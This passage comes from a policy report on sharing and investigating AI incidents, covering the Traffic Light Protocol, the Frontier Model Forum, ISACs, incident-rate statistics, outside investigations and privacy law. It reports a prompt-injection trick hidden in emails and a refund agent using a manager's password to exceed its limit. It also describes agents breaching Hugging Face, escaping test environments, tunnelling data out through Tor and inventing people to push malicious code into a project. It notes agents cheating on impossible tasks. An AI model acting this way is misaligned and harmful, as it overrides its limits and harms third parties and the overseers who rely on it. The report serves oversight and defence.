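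The analyst then marks who may see the item. Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information | What might carry this label in the example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | Which retailers lost money |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The hidden sentence itself, which still works |
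| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | A filter that retailers can install |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of the trick |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to strip invisible text from emails before an agent reads them |

The choice between AMBER and AMBER+STRICT can decide whether a retailer hears about the trick. Under AMBER+STRICT, the competitor may repair its own model but has to ask the sender before warning retailers that use the model. The protocol also relies on trust and restricts only who sees the information, so a competitor could respect the label and still use the information to improve a rival product.

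Companies can share monitoring data by encrypted email, through a shared repository or as an automated feed. Security teams often use STIX, a standard machine-readable format, for feeds. STIX has ready-made fields for network addresses and malicious files but none for prompts. Companies that want to exchange jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) have to agree on their own extension to STIX or send text for a person to read.

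The competitor searches its logs for the hidden sentence and tries it on its own model. If it works, the competitor can add a filter or train the model to resist it. It should test the filter before using it, because text that is rare at one company may be common at another, and the filter could flood reviewers with false alarms. Ideally the competitor also reports back, since the sender can't otherwise find out whether the thieves have moved on.

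### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by the AI industry. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to build channels for sharing safety information, but its members did not sign an agreement to share it until March 2025. Experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining the agreement's scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

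The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to plant harmful examples in training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and which addresses they use
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

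The Forum deliberately keeps its scope narrow, leaving out problems that other channels can handle. The hidden sentence might qualify as a vulnerability because it works on a leading model, but the refund fraud would probably fall outside that scope.

Unlike the Traffic Light Protocol, the agreement also restricts how members may use the information. It permits nine uses, all connected with safety or security. A member may, for example, test its model against another member's collection of jailbreaks, or use that collection to create training data that closes a known safety gap. Outsiders cannot check whether members comply, and the boundary between safety and commercial uses is blurry, since a model that resists jailbreaks is also a better product.

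The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, such as a virus question that either a vaccine researcher or somebody planning an attack might ask. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. This claim is plausible, but it is the Forum's assessment of its own work, and the Forum has not published how many items members exchanged or described an attack that the exchange stopped.

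The most specific public example concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg report, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models this way. If the account is accurate, direct competitors can exchange sensitive detection methods. But all three were protecting their own products from common rivals, which is about the easiest case for cooperation.

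The Forum stays out of mandatory reporting because it thinks such reporting and information sharing among members would interfere with each other, as it explained in its slides for NIST's May workshop. Members share more when they expect something useful in return and do not fear a penalty. If a message to the Forum could start a 72-hour reporting deadline, a lawyer would have to read each one first, and companies would "rationally limit what they share", in the words of the Forum's brief. This is a good argument for keeping the channels separate, but it means that six companies may all know about a danger while no authority does. The Forum is exploring what it could share with governments. Membership doesn't change a company's own legal duties, so a developer that describes an incident to the other five still has to report it wherever the law requires.

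### Other channels

| Channel | Who can take part | What they exchange | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) | Companies in one industry, usually for a fee | Signs of cyberattacks, warnings and advice | Long-established for ordinary cyberattacks |
| AI-ISAC | Not settled | Threats to AI security, across critical infrastructure | None, since it does not appear to have opened |
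| CISA's AI playbook | Partners in CISA's joint programme with industry | Cyber incidents and vulnerabilities that involve AI | Little in public |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can submit an incident and may be considered for membership | Anonymised accounts of incidents | Little in public |
| Companies' threat reports | Anyone can read them | Case studies of misuse | Regular publication, and some references to competitors' reports |

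Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are the best fit for companies that use AI without developing it. The banking, hospital and retail industries each have one, with staff who turn members' raw data into warnings. The retailer in the kettle case could describe the hidden sentence to other retailers without involving an AI lab. But ISACs developed mainly to deal with cyberattacks by outsiders. If the refund agent uses a manager's password on its own initiative, there is no attacker to warn other members about, and the retailer may not think to report the incident to its ISAC.

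The AI-ISAC could fill this gap. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. There is no sign that it has opened since, so it was not available during the incidents of summer 2026.

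Meanwhile, Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that CISA set up a broader body, ANCHOR-CI, in July to expand information sharing across critical infrastructure. It replaces a council that gave participants liability protection, which the new charter omits. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, warns that companies relied on that protection to talk candidly about their weaknesses. An AI-ISAC would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse because the legal risks of AI are unsettled.

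The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (CISA, 2025) is a voluntary guide to an existing partnership. It explains how partners can send information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what protections apply and what CISA does with the information it receives. A company is more likely to share information if it knows what will happen to it, so the explanation of CISA's role may be the most useful part. The protections are less dependable, because Congress has been extending the main US law on sharing cyber threat information for only months at a time, which FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticizes.

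MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started its AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024. The scheme builds on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In ATLAS, the hidden sentence is a form of prompt injection, and this shared name would help two companies recognise the same trick even if the wording differs. The catalogue is less useful when an agent misbehaves without having been attacked.

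Companies can also share information through public threat reports, which require no membership. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes several case studies of covert influence operations. It observes that these operations combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts and seldom use only one platform, which is a good reason to tell other platforms about them. There is a little evidence that competitors read each other's reports, since OpenAI (2025) links to one that Anthropic had published earlier that year. Attackers can read them too, so a company has to leave out some of the details a competitor would need to build a filter. The company also chooses which cases to publish and when.

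### Who contributes and who is left out

A company that spends heavily on monitoring finds more, so it has more to share and less to learn from others, while a company with weak monitoring gets the benefit without the expense. The Forum doesn't publish what each member contributes, so outsiders can't tell whether all six share information or two supply the other four. MITRE's scheme partly addresses free riding, because submitting an incident is one way to become a member. A stricter rule requiring members to contribute a fixed number of items would probably produce many worthless ones.

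Companies also have better reasons to share information about attacks on their systems than about what their own systems do to others. Developers face the same attackers, so a jailbreak embarrasses no company in particular, whereas an agent that takes over a website embarrasses its developer. The episode in which agents wrote messages to each other on a German wiki seems to fit the Forum's category of concerning capabilities, which explicitly includes autonomy, but OpenAI confirmed it publicly only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026). It is not known whether OpenAI had told the other members privately. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents. Until then, the company had mostly written about misalignment in publications such as system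 cards, the documents that accompany new models.

This reluctance is harmful because companies make the same mistakes. On July 29, 2026, the evaluation company Irregular told OpenAI that its models had reached the public internet during a hacking exercise because of a misconfiguration. In one test, the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company after a very similar coincidence. Companies can avoid such coincidences by giving fictional targets names that cannot exist on the internet, such as those ending in ".test", and sharing this advice reveals nothing confidential. An exchange that covers only jailbreaks and hostile actors could easily omit it.

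Much of what companies share is in a form that software cannot use. Threat reports, for example, are long PDF files. Hugging Face wrote in its July 16 disclosure that it had extracted "indicators of compromise", which are traces such as addresses and filenames that others can use to recognise the same intruder. The disclosure didn't list any, so it gave other companies nothing to search their logs for. There can be good reasons to withhold indicators during an investigation.

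A small deployer such as the retailer cannot join the Forum, which plans to expand first to other frontier AI companies. The retailer depends on the developer to warn the provider, and on the provider to pass the warning on. A direct feed would not help much, because the retailer probably has nobody to read it. A filter that arrives with the next software update would be more useful to a company of this size.

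Several Forum members have released open-weight models, but many other such models come from developers outside the Forum. One is the Chinese company Z.ai, and Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to analyse the attack. Chinese developers seem unlikely to join soon, given the reported campaign against distillation. Even a member can do less with a warning about an open-weight model, because it can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, the absence of their developers from the Forum will become a more serious problem.

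### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found each other

One exchange of information about the Hugging Face breach worked well. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that agents had used a previously unknown flaw to take over Artifactory, the internal software server. The next day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Software makers have received such reports for decades, so it was clear whom to tell and what to include. A maker that repairs a flaw can also send the repair to all its customers.

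The same event also showed that agents meant to work alone were cooperating through the server. There was no equivalent of JFrog for this. The leaders of OpenAI's response also didn't yet understand the significance of the cooperation, although another team had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May.

On May 26, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's platform. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents also probed the site for vulnerabilities, nearly two months before the main attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected with the breach, and it does not say that anyone at the company knew about the tokens at the time. If someone had known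 and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could at least have cancelled the tokens and looked for similar activity.

In July, the two companies were in contact three days before they realized, on July 20, that they were investigating the same case. OpenAI naturally asked first whether the intrusion had affected its own data, but the answer could not connect the two investigations. The companies connected them by matching identifiers: two stolen credentials, a storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's server.

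A short message to the large laboratories' security teams, listing the storage account and the hostname, might have done the same on July 16. OpenAI would surely have recognised its own server. Hugging Face may not have found the hostname by then, so the message could have saved anywhere from zero to four days. Those days mattered more to OpenAI than to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. The agents were attacking OpenAI's network between July 13 and July 19, and on the last day they read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

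However, Hugging Face had reason to be careful about what it told the laboratories, because its chief executive suspected one of the leading ones. A neutral intermediary could collect identifiers from the victim and ask each laboratory for matches without revealing the details of the investigation. The Forum already has secure channels to six large developers, but Hugging Face isn't a member, and the Forum's members are the suspects. An AI-ISAC with independent staff would suit this job better, if companies like Hugging Face could join.

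OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day that it understood what had happened and told the public the next day, even though Hugging Face had already gone to the police, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider use of its models for security work. Hugging Face had needed this access a week earlier, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack. Developers could approve the security teams of likely targets in advance, so that those teams don't have to apply during an emergency.

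Other companies waited longer. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were publicly demanding more details. Any laboratory running similar tests needed to know which software the agents had broken out through. OpenAI's first statement described it only as third-party software that stores packages, and did not name Artifactory until July 28. Withholding the name for a week is defensible if it gives the maker time to fix the flaw, but OpenAI could have given it to trusted recipients earlier under a restrictive TLP label.

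The less prominent victims waited longest to be notified. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It was working backwards month by month from the breach, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site. This order is sensible, but it means that someone affected in the spring could easily have heard nothing all summer. The review also found 53 cases in which agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites through unlisted links.

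OpenAI published anonymised summaries of what its agents had done, such as using exposed credentials or leaving "agent spam", meaning posts that a site's owner has to clean up. Other laboratories can learn from these summaries, but the owner of a small website can't use them to tell whether the agents were ever there. The owner would need the dates of the agents' visits and the network addresses they used, or a distinctive piece of text they left behind. With these details, site owners could search their own logs without waiting for OpenAI's review to reach them. Some addresses would also match innocent visitors, so OpenAI would have to explain how reliable each address is.

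## What authorities and researchers can learn from reports

Suppose a national authority receives a short notice that a refund agent used a manager's password to exceed its refund limit. An official checks whether the event happened and whether the agent's provider has already reported it. The official then files the notice under a category, looks for similar cases involving the same model, and decides whether to investigate, but other retailers benefit only if someone tells them what to change.

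*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found little consistency in how governments and independent projects define, classify, monitor and report incidents. It also points out that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself.

### Definitions, categories and counts

The same event can count as an incident in one collection but not in another. The table shows how four definitions compared by Sidhu and colleagues apply when the payment system refuses the stolen password.

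| Source | What counts | Does the refused password count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Probably |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | An event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm | No, but it could be a "hazard" |
| AIAAIC Repository, another public collection | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Only if it becomes public |
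| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" that leads to one of the listed harms | No |

A researcher who simply added these collections together would be mixing near misses with actual harm, and would count some events several times.

Even when everyone uses the same definition of an incident, it is often unclear where one begins and ends. Anthropic counts four break-ins during its hacking tests, but they took place in seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs. The Hugging Face breach was one incident or about 700, depending on whether one counts break-ins or agents. Giving both numbers in a report can avoid most of this confusion.

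Classification schemes also differ, but this is less of a problem. Some sort incidents by cause and others by harm, and a database can use both because they record different information. One cause-based scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, lets editors mark a cause as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the first report contains a guess. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a search by category will miss cases. Categories based on technology also become outdated. A scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other".

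An authority also needs criteria for deciding which cases go to senior staff. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight such criteria on ten incidents, including cyberattacks and psychological harm. They found that the design of the criteria can cause officials to miss cases systematically, and that the criteria depend partly on clear definitions. Ten incidents are enough to expose faults in the criteria, but too few to estimate how often officials would miss cases.

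### Databases that depend on the news

The OECD has tried to reduce the inconsistency with a common form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Only seven of them are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- the AI system's connection with the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
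- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm

The framework makes the date, the country, the developer and the name and version of the system optional. This makes sense for members of the public, who may not know which model was behind a chatbot, but it requires much too little of a company reporting on its own system. Authorities can make more criteria mandatory. None of the 29 criteria covers when somebody detected the incident or how many times people had used the system without trouble. The closest to a count of uses is "breadth of deployment", with options from a pilot project to widespread use.

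The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor currently draws on news coverage rather than on such reports. Perset and colleagues explain that it finds incidents in real time in reputable news media, chosen by web traffic. It records details such as the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, with links to the articles. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, using the common form.

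The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, already accepts submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard. Human editors review each case before including it. But submitters usually learn of cases from public information, so this database also misses most of what happens inside companies.

Incident databases that draw on news reports are good for finding examples of what can go wrong but poor for estimating how often it does, because journalists write about events that are unusual, easy to explain or connected with a famous company. The invented murder tip became news after Anthropic disclosed it. If the refund agent overpays 300 customers, newspapers probably won't mention it. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that editors have become more interested.

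Companies' own monitoring is also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. An authority therefore needs reports from users as well as companies.

### Comparing two companies

Suppose two companies send an authority their figures for the same quarter. Company A reports 40 incidents in 2 billion sessions, and Company B reports 10 in 200 million. When the companies tested their monitors with planted incidents, A's detected 80% and B's detected 20%.

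| | Company A | Company B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 | A, by a factor of 4 |
| Reported incidents per million sessions | 0.02 | 0.05 | B, by a factor of 2.5 |
| Estimated incidents, including those missed | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Estimated incidents per million sessions | 0.025 | 0.25 | B, by a factor of 10 |

The correction divides the reported number by the share of incidents detected. A's 40 reports divided by 0.8 give 50 incidents, and B's 10 divided by 0.2 also give 50. B had its 50 incidents in a tenth as many sessions, so its rate is ten times as high. An authority that published only the first row would embarrass the company with the better monitoring and give both companies a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

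The corrected rates are only estimates. With only ten reports, B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.46 per million, which is still well above A's range of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The detection share is harder to trust, because people can plant only the kinds of incident they have thought of. But even if B's monitors actually caught 40% of incidents, B's rate would be five times A's.

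To make such a comparison, an authority needs each company's number of incidents, the definition used to count them, the amount of activity in the same period, and the estimated share of incidents the company detects, with an explanation of how it made that estimate. A quarterly summary is a better place for these figures than a 72-hour notice. The authority should also choose the unit of activity, since a "session" could be a ten-second question or a ten-hour task.

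An incident rate can vary greatly depending on which activity it covers. Anthropic's first search of its old records found three incidents in about 141,000 hacking tests with possible internet access (about 21 per million). The wider search found four in roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds (about 0.008 per million). The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, even though the models had not behaved any better. Someone deciding whether to run another hacking test needs the first rate.

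The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published unusually complete figures about an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

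The difference is large, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run could lead to others. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use.

### Linking incidents to use

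To calculate incident rates, an authority needs data on both incidents and use, which different companies may hold. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect both kinds of data and connect them. Companies that host models would report the volume of use by industry and region. Application developers would report what people use their applications for and how far the AI can use tools such as a web browser. Governments would combine this data with incident reports, surveys and economic statistics.

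Suppose hospitals report several dosing errors by different applications. Usage data might show that the applications all run on the same model and that most hospitals in the country depend on it. The authority would then have a reason to contact the model's developer at once instead of treating each error as a local fault.

The data would often be commercially sensitive, because figures by industry can show competitors where the gaps in the market are. Voluntary reporting is easier to arrange, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. Stein and colleagues mention a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. A similar law could cover AI, but it would not work as well for open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

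A full system of this kind would take years, but governments could start by collecting incident reports. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues for a structured way to collect reports of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour from developers and the companies that use their models. It points out that private companies hold most of the information about what happens after release. Governments had no systematic reports of harm from social media and reacted only once there was a crisis.

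Stanford HAI adds that a reporting system need not require a new agency or massive spending, which is convincing because a government can start small and expand. It also says that such a system would help governments regulate only where there is a real gap. That is too optimistic if the system collects only reports of failure. Officials would see many complaints about the most popular products and might regulate those, even if a less popular product failed at a higher rate.

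Public registers could supply some of the missing context. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University suggests linking incident reports to government registers that list an AI system's purpose, techniques and responsible parties. Officials could then follow a system through its updates and notice early warning signs. Turri also proposes a mandatory federal repository, whose staff could investigate first-hand reports instead of relying on the press.

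### How outsiders got access

Even good statistics rarely show why an agent ignored its limits. Finding out why usually takes an investigation, and so far outsiders have mostly needed the company's permission to conduct one.

METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues began work at OpenAI's offices that evening and planned to stay for two days. Their first two drafts described gaps in the data. After each one, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more data, first on August 5 and again on August 15. They could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They accepted free computing credits but no other payment.

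Investigators found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas only one or two were earlier believed responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

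OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out three questions that other developers would want answered: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

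Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for an investigation of its four break-ins. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Other reviews have had much tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

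### AISI investigates itself

AISI's incident began on July 25 and ended on July 28, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

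AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved, had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI is right to also plan an independent review by METR, because an organisation that investigates itself chooses which of its mistakes to emphasise.

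Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, AISI could run the main model again. In October, it reported on replays of the scenario with Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often. This result is much stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, because it tests what the model does when the facts change.

### One lesson from three investigations

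In the reports from OpenAI's investigators, AISI and Anthropic, many of the agents had a task they could not complete by permitted means. This common factor would be easy to dismiss in any single report. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. At AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Anthropic concluded that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

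This is a useful lesson, and AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved as intended. But it isn't the whole explanation, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. People outside these organisations also don't know how many agents gave up when given an impossible task. Without that number, they can't tell from the three cases how much this possible cause matters.

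The lesson also came late. AISI's agents went wrong two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the investigators' report was not published until August 26. Nobody was responsible for looking for a common cause and warning other laboratories that ran similar tests.

### The case for a standing investigator

GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious cases. It would also require developers to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they made the fixes and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry. A permanent body could do this work. The EU currently requires neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between developers.

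The best argument for a permanent body is that an invited investigator sees only the companies that invite it, and those companies can choose the questions and the dates. METR depends on good relations with the companies it examines, but an investigator with legal powers would not have to. It could compare incidents at several companies and order a company to keep a sealed copy of a model for later experiments.

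Stein and colleagues cite research finding that accident investigations by safety boards sharply reduced deaths in every mode of transport, but only in high-income countries. A likely reason is that recommendations help only where companies and regulators can afford to act on them. A few rich AI laboratories can meet this condition more easily than the thousands of businesses that use their models.

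OpenAI's staff were forthcoming with guests they had invited, but might say much less to officials with lawyers present. Few people can analyse millions of words of agent transcripts, and most of them already work for the laboratories or for groups such as METR. A new agency would probably have to borrow these analysts at first. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so competitors will at least sometimes give the same outsiders access.

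On balance, the case for a standing investigator is strong, as long as it takes only a few cases a year and leaves punishment to others. Voluntary investigations could continue for other cases.

### Exchange between governments

Models and their mistakes cross borders easily. While AISI, a British agency, was testing an American company's model, the model attacked users of an American platform. Whether one government hears what another has learned currently depends heavily on which companies and agencies already trust each other.

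The fastest recent exchange took place outside incident reporting laws. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They write in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

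This worked because the companies chose to tell the US government and because American and British agencies have long shared secrets. The laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois would not have required a report, because the mathematical discovery had not harmed anyone. A country without such close ties to the US could not count on the same warning.

The EU has a more formal route. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the European Commission and member states share information with countries outside the EU once they have confidentiality agreements with them. The AI Office could then tell American officials what it learned from an incident report, which might be more than California's short form contains. But Article 78(5) only permits this exchange, and governments still have to negotiate the agreements and pay for secure systems. Arnold and Llerena consider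 this burden small compared with the benefit.

US state laws hinder sharing in the other direction. California's SB 53 does not mention foreign governments, and its provision for passing on incident reports does not cover the summaries of risks from internal use. If such a summary is the only place a company describes an escape that hurt nobody, the US federal government and the EU may never learn of it.

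## Privacy, secrecy, liability and competition law

A company may have legal or commercial reasons not to share what it knows, even when it has good channels for doing so. For example, if the provider of the refund agent wants to send its record of the €400 refund to another company, different parts of the record cause different legal or commercial problems.

| Part of the record | Content | Main reason to withhold it |
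|---|---|---|
| Time and customer | 14:03:22, customer 58213 | Privacy |
| Customer's message | "My kettle arrived broken. I'm in hospital until Friday." | Privacy |
| Agent's instructions | Approve claims under €50 without asking for a photo | Trade secrets and security |
| Reviewer's note | "Same fault as last week. Left running." | Liability |
| Use by this retailer | 41,000 sessions this month, and the price per session | Competition law |

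Without revealing any of this, the provider could tell others that its agent misreads prices. But anyone checking that explanation needs much of the record.

### Personal data and promises to customers

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The customer's number counts because the retailer can use it to look up her name. Her message concerns her health, and the GDPR restricts health data more tightly than other personal data.

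Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to share personal data and may share only what the purpose requires. A legal duty to report an incident provides a basis. For a voluntary warning to a competitor, the company would usually have to argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the customer's. This is easy to argue if the warning quotes a hidden instruction from an email, but very hard if it reveals details of someone's hospital stay.

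Contracts can be stricter than the law. A provider typically promises each retailer that it will use the retailer's data only as instructed, so if it finds the same fault at six retailers, it may be unable to show any of them the others' records. The companies can agree in advance on an exception for safety incidents. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, will probably refuse, and then companies will share the least data about the most sensitive uses of AI.

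Removing a customer's name and number from a record is not enough to protect her. If she posted online at 14:10 that a shop had just refunded ten times the price of her kettle, anyone with the record could match it to her post by the time and amount, and learn that she was in hospital.

The provider could give only the date of each event, but investigators often need exact times. In the Hugging Face breach, an upload and the leak it caused were three minutes apart. The provider could instead shift every time by the same secret amount. This preserves the order of events and the gaps between them, but the recipient can no longer match the record with its own logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing exact identifiers, the kind of detail that privacy measures tend to remove.

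### Redaction, aggregation and differential privacy

Redaction removes selected parts of a record. Software can find most names and account numbers, but if it catches 99% of the names in a million messages with one name each, 10,000 names remain. It might also miss private details in a sentence that contains no name, such as one about a hospital visit. Deleting every message would be safer for privacy, but would also remove any hidden instructions in them.

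Aggregation replaces individual records with totals, often with a minimum group size, as in Anthropic's Clio. Comparing totals can still reveal something about one person. For example, if a retailer's count of customers who mentioned a hospital stay rises from 12 to 13 after one more customer writes in, anyone who knows who that customer is learns that they mentioned a hospital stay.

Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the results. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

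P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the guarantee stricter. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so a result that has a 10% chance without the customer's data has between about a 6% and a 16.5% chance with it. The result therefore reveals little about her.

When each person adds at most one to a count, the usual method is to add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, which is 2 here. The published count is then within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time.

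| What the retailer counts in a quarter | True count | Likely published count |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who received too much money | 1,200 | 1,194 to 1,206 |
| Customers for whom the agent used a manager's password | 1 | −5 to 7 |

The noise hardly affects the first figure but makes the second useless, and the most serious incidents are usually the rarest. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, because the ε values of the releases add up. A retailer that publishes a count every week with ε = 0.5 reaches a total ε of 26 in a year, which gives a regular customer practically no protection. To keep the yearly total at 0.5, the retailer would have to add so much noise that a weekly count could easily be wrong by 300.

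Differential privacy suits the large usage figures that authorities need to calculate incident rates. For a single serious incident, it is better to give the detailed record to a few people who must keep it confidential. This protects customers less reliably than differential privacy does, because it depends on those people keeping the record confidential and on their computers being secure.

### Trade secrets and public records

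A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The rule about photos might qualify. Disclosing it would also create a security risk, because a thief who read it would learn to claim €49. The provider could replace the rule with a short description, such as "small claims need less evidence", but an investigator could not test the agent properly using only that description.

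A company can share a trade secret with an authority without losing legal protection for it if the authority has to keep it confidential. Public records laws can undermine that confidentiality because they let anyone, including a competitor, request government documents. California's SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports, summaries of risks from the internal use of AI models, and employees' whistleblower reports from the state's public records law.

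SB 53 also lets developers protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the safety documents they have to publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is sensible because readers at least learn that something is missing.

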